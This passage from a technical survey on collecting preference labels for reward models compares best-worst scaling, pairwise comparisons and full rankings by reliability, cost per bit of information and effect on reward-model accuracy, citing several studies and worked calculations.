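Best-worst scaling separated the models far better than ratings did on CNN/DailyMail, where most summaries were faithful and workers gave many of them a 4 or 5. Ratings did slightly better on XSum, where the summaries varied more in quality. Several responses from one policy are probably more like the CNN/DailyMail summaries, which favors comparisons. But agreement on individual summaries, which matters more for a reward model, was low with every method. In the last row, workers also marked on a three-point scale how much better the best summary was than the worst.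 This nearly doubled the agreement on CNN/DailyMail with little extra effort.

*Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* (Liang, Glover and Hawkins, 2026) compared best-worst scaling with full rankings. About 100 people ranked ten life values, such as security and achievement, twice, minutes apart. Another 100 did a best-worst task twice, and 148 people did each task once. The best-worst answers were more consistent over time, and the two methods gave broadly similar orders. But the best-worst task used 11 sets of five or six values, so people judged each value six times, while the ranking task recorded only one order. Some of the extra consistency must come from averaging over these repeated judgments. A fairer test for preference labeling would compare a single ranking of four responses with a single best-and-worst label on the same four.

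The average person never chose about two of the ten values as best or worst, so those values tied at a score of zero. Liang and colleagues see this as an advantage, because in a ranking people must order even the options they neither love nor hate.

The best and worst choices may not be equally reliable, although the maxdiff model treats them as if they were. In *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025), two pairs of human annotators agreed on the best text with a $\kappa$ of 0.56 and 0.51, and on the worst with 0.62 and 0.65. The paper suggests that its data made the worst text easier to identify. The worst might be the harder choice among responses from a strong language model, where obvious failures are rare.

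### Ratings that compete with best-worst scaling

Han and colleagues argue that a simple slider can replace best-worst scaling in large collections. They first built a careful ranking of product reviews through repeated best-worst choices. Workers marked the best and worst of four reviews, then compared those two with two more reviews at a time, until every review was in a top, middle or bottom group. Three rounds of this, each splitting every group from the round before, produce 27 ordered groups and take three times as much work as one round.

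The researchers then had workers rate 100 reviews on different scales, collecting ten ratings per review on each scale. A slider from negative to positive was the fastest to use and gave an order close to the best-worst ranking. Its average ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with the stars the reviewers had given. This shows that a faster method can come close to best-worst scaling when the question is easy, but not that sliders are more accurate, because the best-worst ranking was the main standard of comparison. Chatbot responses were harder to rate, and the correlation between workers using the slider was only about 0.3. The researchers did not try best-worst scaling on those responses.

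Language models can also do the labeling. In *You are an expert annotator*, Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 judge the intensity of emotions in tweets. Scores from its best-worst choices correlated at 0.78 with human scores, compared with at most 0.62 when it rated tweets one at a time and 0.66 when it rated four in one prompt. Seeing several tweets together therefore explains only a small part of the gain. But the human scores came from best-worst scaling too, which gave that method an advantage. The paper also tested news headlines that people had rated from 0 to 100. When the prompt asked about all six emotions at once, as the original survey had, GPT-3.5's ratings on a ten-point scale matched the human scores better than its best-worst choices did for five of the six. The best format for a model may thus depend on how people produced the labels it has to match.

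### When each response appears only once

Most of these studies collected many judgments of each item, but a response in preference data usually appears in only one set, under one prompt. The counting score is then nearly useless, because with one label on four responses, the best response scores 1, the worst scores −1, and the other two score 0, and these scores can't be compared between prompts.

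A developer could copy the survey design within each prompt, but this would take many responses. If each response appears in eight sets of four and never shares a set with the same response twice, it must be grouped with 24 others. The smallest such design has 25 responses and 50 sets for a single prompt. Most developers would rather collect those 50 labels on 50 different prompts.

The reward model has to link the sets instead. It computes each score from the text, so a preference for clear explanations under one prompt can affect the scores of clear explanations under any other prompt. Training on the maxdiff loss needs no repeated responses. In effect, it averages over responses with similar qualities, whereas best-worst scaling averages over repeated judgments of the same item. How well this works depends on whether the reward model picks out the qualities labelers cared about, which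 split-half reliability can't measure.

The published reliabilities therefore overstate how good a single label is. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a rough idea of the difference. If scores based on $n$ judgments per item have reliability $R$, scores based on one judgment have a reliability of about

$$\frac{R}{n-(n-1)R}.$$

In the study by Abdalla and colleagues, each half of the data contained about eight judgments of each sentence pair, and $R$ was 0.84. The formula gives an estimate of 0.40 for a single judgment, assuming that the errors in different judgments are independent. This estimate fits the low agreement on individual summaries better than 0.84 does.

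### Best-worst labels in preference datasets

Best-worst labels are rare in preference data for language models, and no large public collection of human judgments on chatbot responses seems to use them. The nearest example is a project on captions for internet memes, *From Perception to Punchline*, in which Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on pairs of memes that shared an image. To test the models, they recruited 100 people to mark the funniest and least funny of three memes at a time, then combined the answers into a ranking of the 10 to 15 memes for each image. This follows the survey design, with the image serving as the prompt and each caption appearing in several sets.

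The best of their reward models matched the human rankings closely. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.77 or 0.78 on all five test images. Before training, it was between 0.05 and 0.29. Reward models built on other networks did much worse with the same training. Best-worst scaling can therefore produce a useful test set for a reward model, but five images are a small sample, and the experiment did not compare best-worst labels with pairs as training data.

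*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) also uses best-worst scaling for evaluation. Its annotators made 718 judgments on sets of four sentences, marking the most and least intense praise in each set. The researchers used the resulting scores to check ratings by language models. In both projects, the researchers needed accurate scores for a small collection of texts and could show each text several times.

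## The cost per bit of preference information

Ranking a full list takes a labeler longer than comparing a pair, but it gives the developer more information. This information is usually measured in *bits*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand. The cost per bit is the labeler's time divided by the number of bits. Longer rankings look much more efficient on this measure, unless labelers make more mistakes on long lists or have to keep rereading the responses.

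### The most that each label can carry

A label with $N$ equally likely values carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits. It carries less if the developer could partly predict it or if the labeler makes mistakes.

| Label | Possible answers | Ceiling in bits | Bits per response read |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Best of four | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Best and worst of four | 12 | 3.58 | 0.90 |
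| Ordered top two of four | 12 | 3.58 | 0.90 |
| Full ranking of four | 24 | 4.58 | 1.15 |
| Full ranking of seven | 5,040 | 12.3 | 1.76 |
| Full ranking of nine | 362,880 | 18.5 | 2.05 |

A nine-way ranking gives the order of 36 pairs but only 18.5 bits of information, because many of the pairwise results follow from others. With three responses and nothing known in advance, learning that A beats B gives 1 bit. Because B has lost once, its chance of beating C falls to one third, so comparing B with C gives 0.92 bits on average. If B beats C, then A must beat C too, and the third comparison adds nothing. Otherwise A and C are equally likely to win, and the third comparison adds 1 bit. It adds 0.67 bits on average, which brings the total to 2.58 bits, or $\log_2 6$.

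The 36 pairs in a nine-way ranking contribute an average of about half a bit each. If labelers made no errors, a developer could recover the whole order from 19 well-chosen pairs.

### Correcting for labelers' errors

Suppose a labeler orders each pair wrongly with probability $p$. The label then carries

$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits about the true order. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, use this quantity to work out how many unreliable comparisons it takes to sort a list. It falls from 1 bit with no errors to zero when the labeler guesses.

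Nobody observes $p$ directly, but we can estimate it from how often labelers agree. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed on 72.6% of pairs. If two labelers are each right with probability $q$ and err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.726.$$

This gives $q = 0.836$, so each labeler is right about 84% of the time and a pair carries about 0.36 bits. An error rate of 16% removes almost two thirds of the information. For the held-out labelers, who agreed 77.3% of the time, the same calculation gives 87% accuracy and 0.44 bits per pair.

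The estimate assumes that the labelers are equally accurate, that their errors are independent, and that every pair is equally hard, but any of these assumptions can fail. A labeler who is right 95% of the time and one who is right 75% of the time would also agree on about 72.5% of pairs. If both labelers share a bias, such as a taste for long answers, the calculation will overstate their accuracy.

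Even if the agreement rate is exact, the figure of 0.36 bits is only a rough guide, also because some pairs of responses are closer than others. Suppose labelers can only guess on half of the pairs and are right 97.5% of the time on the other half. They still agree 72.6% of the time overall, but their average accuracy is only 74%. A developer who knew which pairs were close would get 0.83 bits from each clear pair and nothing from the rest, for an average of 0.42 bits per label. A developer who couldn't tell them apart would get only 0.17.

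Repeated labels can make up for errors, but they add to the cost. Gu and Xu describe a simple procedure in which the developer keeps collecting labels for a pair until the odds that one response is better are high enough. If labelers are right 84% of the time and err independently, one response must lead by three votes for the developer to be 99% sure it is better. That takes about 4.4 labels on average.

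Errors reduce the information in rankings too. Suppose three responses have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, but the developer doesn't know which response has which score. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a ranking carries 0.62 bits about their order, or 24% of its ceiling. A single pair from the three carries 0.26 bits on average, or 26% of its ceiling. Reducing both ceilings by the same percentage is therefore a reasonable approximation, as long as labelers make no more errors in rankings than the model assumes.

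### A simple model of labeling time

A labeler has to read the prompt, read each response and put the responses in order. A simple model adds up the three:

$$\text{time} = t_{\text{prompt}} + K\, t_{\text{response}} + t_{\text{sort}} \log_2 K!$$

The last term adds a fixed time for each bit of the final order, since an efficient sort needs roughly one comparison per bit. The figures below use 60 seconds for the prompt, 40 seconds for each response and 10 seconds per bit for sorting. These values are illustrative, not measurements.

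| Label | Seconds per label | Seconds per bit, at the ceiling | Prompts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 150 | 150 | 24 |
| Full ranking of four | 266 | 58 | 13.5 |
| Full ranking of nine | 605 | 33 | 6 |

Long lists take less time per bit, even when prompts are short, because they spread the reading over more bits. With 5 seconds of prompt reading, each bit takes 95 seconds with pairs, 46 with four-way rankings and 30 with nine-way rankings. But long lists cover a narrower range of prompts, and that range may matter more for the reward model than extra bits about the same prompts.

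A best-and-worst label on four responses would take 256 seconds, or 71 seconds per bit. According to the model, the labeler could then order the middle two in another 10 seconds and add one more bit. This is too optimistic if those two are nearly equal, because the extra choice then takes longer and gives less information.

The model also assumes that labelers remember every response after one reading. At the other extreme, a labeler might reread both responses for every pair, taking 90 seconds per pair including the decision. A four-way ranking would then take 10 minutes and a nine-way ranking 55 minutes. The next table shows the cost per bit after correcting for errors.

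| Assumptions | Pair | Ranking of four | Ranking of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading, 84% accuracy | 421 s | 163 s | 92 s |
| Rereading for every pair, 84% accuracy | 421 s | 367 s | 501 s |
| Rereading, accuracy down to 80% in rankings | 421 s | 471 s | 643 s |

Accounting for rereading alone makes the nine-way ranking the most expensive format per bit. If accuracy in rankings also falls from 84% to 80%, the original order reverses completely and pairs become the cheapest.

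If labelers didn't reread, accuracy would have to fall much further before longer rankings lost their cost advantage. If labelers stayed 84% accurate on lists of four, nine-way rankings would lose their advantage over four-way ones when accuracy on lists of nine fell to about 76%. They would cost more per bit than pairs only if it fell below about 66%. A developer would have to measure how accuracy changes with list length on their own task.

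### Published times and prices

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports labeling times of 10 seconds to 5 minutes per pair, at a cost of $0.10 to $0.70. At 0.36 bits per label, that would be about $0.28 to $1.96 per bit.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) timed 21 evaluators, who each judged 100 items from a harmlessness dataset and 100 from a helpfulness dataset. Excluding pauses longer than 30 seconds, they took 56 to 57 seconds per judgment on average, with a median of 47 to 48 seconds. Annotators averaged 419 seconds per pair in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), where they had to read a source document, a deliberately difficult question and two long answers. The 150 seconds in the example falls between these averages.

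CH-Wang and colleagues' timings support the idea that further judgments take little extra time once someone has read the responses. When annotators also highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons for each one, the total rose by only 9%, to 455 seconds per pair, even though they marked about five passages in each response. Other additions take longer, however. The evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* spent another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes per item explaining their reasoning aloud afterwards.

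CH-Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite each disliked passage in turn, and paired each version of the response with the next. One annotation session could thus produce an average of 10.4 pairs instead of one. They caution against simply counting pairs, and their own results show why. They trained policies on different sets of pairs and rated the policies with Elo scores, the system used in chess, based on human comparisons:

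| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| Two sampled responses | 277 | 1465 |
| Original and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| Each version and the next | 1,303 | 1634 |

Most of the improvement came without increasing the number of pairs. Using almost five times as many pairs added a small further gain, which was not statistically significant.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that comparing two summaries costs $0.67 with a human labeler, assuming pay of $0.11 per 50 words for 304 words, and $0.06 with a language model. Paying by the word makes rankings cheaper per bit when the prompt is long, because the labeler is paid to read the prompt only once. In OpenAI's summarization data, showing four summaries instead of two adds 17% to the reading. At the same rate, and with no extra pay for sorting, a ranking of four would cost about $0.79, or $0.17 per bit if it carries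 the maximum possible information.

*HRLAIF* (2024) reports a price of ¥6.3 per pair when three people label each one, and about ¥150 per prompt for nine responses. At ¥6.3 per pair, all 36 pairs would cost ¥227, while ¥150 pays for about 24, enough to sort the nine responses if the labels are reliable. GPT-3.5 could label the same nine responses for ¥0.32, but it was much less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open questions.

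Accuracy can matter as much as price. Liu and colleagues compared several labeling methods against their carefully verified human labels. On objective questions, people working without language models matched the verified labels 81% of the time, while language models shown similar examples labeled by people matched them 93% of the time. If the verified labels are correct, this increase raises the information in each label from 0.30 to 0.63 bits, which reduces the cost per bit more than halving the price of a label would.

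These studies measured the time or price of pairwise comparisons only, so they can't show how much time or money it would take to rank the same responses. WMT's judges took about 104 seconds per five-way ranking in 2016, or 15 seconds per bit if each ranking carried the maximum information, but they were comparing translations of single sentences.

### How many queries theory requires

Theorists ask how many questions it takes to find a nearly best item among $n$, or to put all $n$ in nearly the right order. A nearly best item here is one that would beat the true best with probability greater than $1/2 - \varepsilon$, and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* shows that if people pick only the winner from each set of $k$ items, the number of questions needed is of the order

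$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

The number of questions needed doesn't depend on $k$, so asking people to choose the best of nine items takes no fewer questions than asking them to choose between two, apart from a constant factor. If people rank their top $m$ items in each set, the number of questions falls by a factor of about $m$. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) finds the same pattern for recovering the full order.

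The information gained by choosing the best response grows slowly with the size of the set, because a larger set makes it harder for any one response to win. Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine unknown quantities such as scores. For $k$ equally good responses under the Plackett-Luce model, choosing the best supplies a total of $1 - 1/k$. This is 0.5 for a pair, 0.75 for four responses and never more than 1. Choosing the best of a hundred responses supplies 0.99, slightly less than two pairwise comparisons.

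A full ranking supplies more Fisher information because it contains $k-1$ choices. The total is 1.92 for four responses and 6.17 for nine, or 3.8 and 12.3 times as much as a pair. The maximum number of bits grows faster, to 4.6 and 18.5 times that of a pair. In the cost model, nine-way rankings therefore cost about a third as much as pairs for the same Fisher information, compared with about a fifth for the same maximum number of bits. For a list of any length, the Fisher information per response read is less than four times that of a pair.

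Ren, Liu and Shroff (2018), in *PAC Ranking from Pairwise and Listwise Queries*, prove that larger sets reduce the number of questions by at most a constant factor in the worst case if even the weakest item has some minimum chance against the strongest. Their simulations still needed fewer questions with larger sets. When items differ more widely than that, larger sets can save much more, because one question can rule out many weak items. *A Nearly Instance Optimal Algorithm for Top-k Ranking* (2017) concludes that pairs can be as helpful as larger sets unless the problem is very easy. Responses sampled from a single policy are often close in quality, so picking a winner from a long list of them is likely to be a poor use of reading time.

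Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, study rankings in a setting closer to training a reward model. Like Zhu and colleagues, they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features. The developer chooses which responses to show for each prompt, and wants the final policy's reward to fall as little as possible below the best available. After $T$ rankings of $K$ responses, their main bound on this shortfall is proportional to

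$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{TK}},$$

leaving aside logarithms and a term that matters less as $T$ grows. Earlier bounds had become worse with longer rankings. The new bound shows that, for a given shortfall, doubling $K$ halves the number of rankings needed. This resembles the saving that Wang and colleagues get by treating one ranking as $K/2$ independent comparisons.

But $TK$ is also the number of responses that labelers read. Nine-way rankings on 2,000 prompts and pairs on 9,000 prompts both involve 18,000 responses, so the bound is the same for both. Any saving in labeling time would have to come from reading fewer prompts or from constants the bound omits. Lee and colleagues also prove a lower bound of $d/(K\sqrt{T})$ on the shortfall. This is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, so the theory doesn't rule out rankings doing better.

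In their experiments, the shortfall shrank as $K$ rose from 2 to 7, but they compared equal numbers of rankings, so a larger $K$ meant more reading. They also generated the rankings from true scores supplied by a reward model, so their simulated labelers followed the Plackett-Luce model and did not tire. *K-Sort Arena* (2024), which ranks generative models by people's preferences, likewise found that comparing four outputs at a time reached a stable ranking about twice as fast as comparing two. Going from four to six gave a smaller improvement, and the researchers settled on four.

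A complete order is expensive to recover from unreliable pairs. Gu and Xu prove that sorting a long list of $n$ items takes about

$$\left(\frac{1}{I(p)} + \frac{1}{(1-2p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}}\right) n\log_2 n$$

comparisons. With labelers who are right 84% of the time, the factor in brackets is about 3.4, compared with 1 for perfect labelers. Their proof assumes a fixed error rate and a fresh, independent answer each time someone repeats a question. If each pair can be compared only once, no method can reliably recover the whole order of a long list.

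### Choosing informative comparisons

A comparison gives less information if the developer can guess its result. Suppose A beats B and C beats D. Comparing the two winners, A and C, gives a full bit, because each is equally likely to be better. Comparing B and C gives only 0.65 bits on average, because C won its comparison and B lost, so C is probably better. There is a one-in-six chance that B beats C, which would settle the order of all four items. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) uses such cases to show that the information from a comparison depends on which items it pairs. It recommends cheap ratings for an initial sort, then comparisons among the top contenders.

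A reward model can help choose which pairs to label. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) suggest choosing pairs where the model's estimates don't make clear which response is better. Suppose the estimated score gap is between 0.5 and 4.5 for one pair and between −0.3 and 0.5 for another. Zhao and Jun would choose the second pair, because its range includes zero and either response could be better. Many earlier methods would choose the first because its range is wider, even though its winner is already clear. On real preference datasets, Zhao and Jun's methods needed fewer labels than earlier ones.

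Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, had a policy write eight responses to each prompt, then selected one pair for labeling. Generating responses costs less than having them read, and the labeler still read only two. Choosing the pair with the smallest predicted gap produced better policies than choosing at random, and choosing the pair with the largest gap did worst. The labeler was a reward model whose answers counted as correct however close the responses were, so some of the advantage would probably disappear with human labelers.

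The best pairs are hard for the reward model but easy for labelers. If the reward model gives each response a 50% chance of being better and labelers are 84% accurate, the label carries the full 0.36 bits. If labelers are also evenly split, a single label carries no information about which response is better, although many labels together could show that the two are about equal. Liu and colleagues search for pairs similar to those their reward model got wrong, and discard any pair whose better response the annotator can't determine.

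The best strategy also depends on the size of the annotation budget. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that when labels were scarce, choosing pairs for their expected information worked better than choosing them at random. With a virtually unlimited budget, a method that aggregates many comparisons into an overall ranking worked best.

Choosing pairs well narrows the gap with rankings, but a pair gives at most one bit. In the cost model, a perfectly chosen pair gives that bit in 150 seconds. A four-way ranking takes 266 seconds, so it gives more new information per second if at least 1.8 of its possible 4.6 bits are new to the developer. A nine-way ranking needs at least 4.0 new bits out of a possible 18.5. Developers can also choose which responses to rank. When Lee and colleagues selected sets of three responses to reduce the reward model's uncertainty,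 the shortfall was 0.22 on a web-search dataset and 0.17 on a chat dataset, compared with 0.29 and 0.21 for random sets.

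## Effects on reward model accuracy under a fixed budget

A fixed annotation budget can pay for pairs on many prompts or for longer lists on fewer prompts. Longer lists give more pairs for the money, but those pairs cover fewer prompts. Three nine-way rankings, for example, give 108 pairs on only three prompts, while the reward model has to score responses to prompts that no labeler saw. The value of the extra pairs also depends on how much their information overlaps. Most experiments use simulated labelers, so their results only partly apply to human labelers.

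### Effective sample size

Lambert describes the comparisons from one prompt as highly correlated. Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they interview several people from one village, and they have a standard discount for it. If $m$ observations all have correlation $r$ with one another, they count as

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent observations. This number is the *effective sample size*. It comes from the variance of an average, which is $s^2/m$ for independent observations with variance $s^2$. Correlation multiplies that variance by $1+(m-1)r$, because each observation also varies together with the $m-1$ others.

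If $r$ is 0.3, the 36 pairs of a nine-way ranking count as $36/11.5$, or about 3, and the six pairs of a four-way ranking count as $6/2.5 = 2.4$. Reading five more responses therefore adds less than one pair's worth of evidence. A ranking of any length counts as at most $1/r$, or about 3.3 pairs.

The next table shows how many effective pairs a labeler produces per hour, based on this discount and the labeling times from the earlier cost model.

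| Correlation $r$ | Separate pairs | Rankings of four | Rankings of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 81 | 214 |
| 0.1 | 24 | 54 | 48 |
| 0.3 | 24 | 32 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 23 | 12 |

With these times, four-way rankings beat separate pairs if $r$ is below about 0.48. Nine-way rankings beat four-way ones only if $r$ is below about 0.08.

The value of 0.3 is illustrative, and no single correlation describes a ranking exactly. Under the Plackett-Luce model with equally good responses, the results of A against B and A against C have a correlation of 1/3, while A against B and C against D are independent. Measured by Fisher information, a nine-way ranking split into pairs is then worth 10.8 separate pairs, and a four-way ranking is worth 3.6. An $r$ of 0.3 gives much lower estimates for long lists. It might still be closer to the truth, since the Plackett-Luce model leaves out the labeler's personal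 tastes and does not account for how well what the reward model learns from one prompt carries over to others.

A developer who already has rankings can measure how much less the extra pairs from each ranking improve accuracy than pairs from new prompts do. They would train one reward model on a single pair from each ranking and another on all the pairs, then add pairs from new prompts to the first dataset until the two models were equally accurate on unseen prompts.

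### More prompts or more responses in training

The most direct test trained policies, not reward models. Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, started from Anthropic's human-labeled pairs and had two older language models, Curie and Alpaca, write extra responses. A reward model then ranked all the responses, including the original pairs, so the final rankings were simulated. Each training set contained 48,000 responses, divided in one of three ways. The researchers trained policies either with a listwise loss or by having them imitate the top response, and a second reward model scored the results:

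| Policy and training method | 24,000 prompts, 2 responses | 16,000 prompts, 3 responses | 12,000 prompts, 4 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, listwise loss | 53.78 | 54.67 | 55.30 |
| OPT-1.3B, imitation | 52.63 | 54.18 | 55.06 |
| LLaMA-7B, listwise loss | 55.16 | 55.89 | 57.50 |
| LLaMA-7B, imitation | 54.63 | 55.53 | 56.13 |

Using four responses per prompt on half as many prompts gave higher reward model accuracy in every row of the table, and again with an eighth of the data. GPT-4's comparisons of the LLaMA policies also favored this approach.

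This is weaker evidence for longer rankings than it looks. OPT-1.3B gained more from longer lists with imitation (2.4 points) than with the listwise loss (1.5 points), even though imitation uses only the best response and ignores the order of the rest. The best of four responses is usually better than the best of two, so longer lists gave the policy better examples to copy. The listwise method also includes an imitation term, so it shares this advantage. A reward model doesn't imitate responses, so it wouldn't benefit in the same way. The simulated labeler also ranked four responses as consistently as two, which people may not do.

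Research on search engines found the opposite. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) fixed the total number of passages that a language model had marked as relevant, and spread them over all the queries or concentrated them on a half, a third or a quarter. The quality of the top ten results fell as the number of passages per query rose. The paper recommends covering more queries when labels are expensive, and increasing both queries and passages per query when a language model supplies labels cheaply. The result may not carry over to reward models, because a second relevant passage may add little to what a search engine learns from the first, whereas a second bad response can expose a reward model to a new kind of mistake. It does show that the best way to spend a fixed labeling budget depends on the task.

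In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much reward models gain from more data. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label pairs of responses, then trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. They tested the smaller models by *best-of-N* selection, in which a policy writes $N$ responses and the reward model picks one, and treated the large model's scores as the true quality. Each prompt supplied 300 pairs with no response in common, and the data grew from 600 pairs on two prompts to 300,000 pairs on 1,000 prompts.

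The best quality that selection could reach on 128 new prompts rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of pairs. On this curve, each doubling of the data adds only 10% to 13% of the total gain between the smallest and largest datasets. In the earlier table, four-way rankings gave about 35% more effective pairs per hour than separate pairs when $r$ was 0.3. At the largest dataset size, 35% more data would add about 4% of that total gain. If human labels follow a similar curve, the choice between pairs and short rankings may matter less than one would expect from the debate over it.

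Aouad and colleagues always used 300 pairs per prompt, so their experiments don't test whether fewer pairs on more prompts would have worked better. They also analyze a simplified model in which every response has its own independent quality. In that model, comparing every pair within a group of about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses achieves, with enough data, at least 71% of the gain that any choice of $M$ pairs could support, so concentrating labels on few responses does limited harm. But a real reward model learns general qualities from the text, which is the main reason to use more prompts, and the simplified model leaves this out.

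The evidence from human labels is only indirect. CH-Wang and colleagues gained little from adding more pairs from the same annotation sessions. This is consistent with pairs from one prompt being highly correlated, but their pairs came from successive rewrites of a response, not from a ranking.

### Choosing pairs from a longer list

A developer can also generate many responses per prompt and train on only some of the pairs. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade responses from 0 to 9, then used DPO to train policies on equally large sets of pairs, each set with a different gap between the paired grades. Pairs two or three points apart gave the best policies. The average benchmark score of these policies was 1.3 points higher than with pairs one point apart, and 5.4 points higher than with pairs at least four points apart. He, Zhang and colleagues think that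 the pairs with close grades were too noisy and those with wide gaps too easy.

The quality of the winning response mattered even more. With the same spread of gaps, pairs with a winner graded 8 or 9 did 9.4 points better than pairs with a winner graded 6 or less. A policy seems to learn more from two good answers with a visible difference than from an excellent answer paired with a terrible one.

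These results come from machine grades and policies, so the best gap could differ for human labels and reward models. Selecting pairs by their gap can also distort the size of the fitted score differences, as the first-against-last split did. Still, the results are evidence against the common practice of keeping only the best and worst response from each list.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

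Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that labelers could instead compare responses to different prompts, judging which response better answers its own prompt. A reward model computes each score from a prompt and a response, so its loss works equally well when the two prompts differ.

Sun and colleagues' main argument for comparing responses across prompts is that the labels are more accurate. Responses that one policy writes to the same prompt are often close in quality, which makes labels for those pairs unreliable. If quality within a prompt follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model, they choose the better of two responses to the same prompt 67.5% of the time. Responses to different prompts usually differ more, because the policy handles some prompts better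 than others. If average quality varies between prompts as much as quality varies within them, labelers choose correctly in 72.5% of cross-prompt comparisons. Sun and colleagues prove that cross-prompt labels are at least as accurate on average as same-prompt labels for a broad class of symmetric, single-peaked quality distributions.

Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee more useful labels. Some of the gain comes from recognizing which prompt the policy handles better, which doesn't help a reward model choose between two responses to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues tested whether the labels help with that choice. They trained small reward models on 40,000 simulated labels for responses from six policies, then had each model choose the best of 500 responses to a single prompt. Reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons chose better responses than those trained on same-prompt comparisons.

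Cross-prompt labels helped more when the responses to a prompt were closer in quality. In one test, each pair consisted of the two responses in the middle of the quality range, out of ten generated for a prompt. Same-prompt labels on these pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, while cross-prompt labels worked much better. The advantage mostly disappeared when the pairs were the best and worst of the ten. Randomly sampled pairs had quality gaps close to those of the middle pairs, which suggests that ordinary preference data would benefit from cross-prompt labels.

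People might find these comparisons much harder. The simulated labeler was a reward model that scores every response, so it could compare a poem with a piece of code as easily as two poems. A person may have no common scale for the two, and would have to read both prompts. In the earlier cost model, this raises the time per comparison from 150 to 210 seconds, so 40,000 cross-prompt labels would take as long as 56,000 ordinary ones. Sun and colleagues compared equal numbers of labels, which doesn't account for this extra time. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) also tests cross-prompt comparisons, using eight methods of choosing what to label, but finding out how hard they are for people requires human labelers.

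Mostly same-prompt labels with a small share of cross-prompt labels might be the most practical dataset. Same-prompt labels don't fix the zero point of each prompt's scores, so adding cross-prompt labels would make scores more comparable between prompts. Labelers could still do most of their work in the easier same-prompt format.

### How accuracy figures can mislead

How a developer builds a test set can make one label format look more accurate than another. Accuracy here is the share of held-out pairs that the reward model puts in the right order, with equal scores counting as half right, as in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025).

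The worst mistake is to split rankings into pairs and then divide the pairs at random between training and testing. Suppose a developer holds out one pair from a nine-way ranking and trains on the other 35. A reward model that only memorized how often each response won would get the held-out pair right unless the two responses were neighbors in the ranking, in which case it would have to guess. Eight of the 36 possible pairs are neighbors, so its expected accuracy is $(28+4)/36$, or 89%. With a four-way ranking the figure is 75%, and with separate pairs on different prompts it is 50%. Longer lists would appear to produce better reward models even if none of the models had learned anything about quality. Keeping all of a prompt's pairs on the same side of the split, as Aouad and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

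Easy pairs can also inflate accuracy. If a reward model gave the earlier responses A, B, C and D their exact true scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, it would still match labelers' choices on neighboring pairs only 73.1% of the time, because labelers make mistakes. It would match them 95.3% of the time on A against D, and 81.8% of the time across all six pairs. Adding a terrible fifth response with a score of −4 would raise the same model's average to 88.3%. Researchers can therefore compare accuracy between formats only on a common test set. Reporting accuracy separately for close and distant pairs also helps.

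For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6%. These figures are close to the 72.6% agreement between two training labelers, so a reward model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler's choice did. The small drop for held-out labelers suggests that the models mostly learned preferences that the labelers shared.

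The figures don't show whether rankings were better value than pairs, because all the reward models were trained on rankings, with each ranking's pairs in one batch, and none on separately collected pairs of equal cost. Zhu and colleagues' simulations don't show this either, because they varied only the loss.

### Test sets with more than two responses

Accuracy is useful mainly for predicting how well a policy will do after training against the reward model. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied which test sets best predict this. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of reversed labels. They then treated each model in turn as the true human preference and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the copy's accuracy and how much true quality a policy gained by optimizing against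 the copy.

Accuracy on ordinary pairs predicted these gains moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies.

Testing on five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO, but the five-response test also had more data. When Wen and colleagues held the total number of responses constant, more responses per prompt still generally worked better than more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew.

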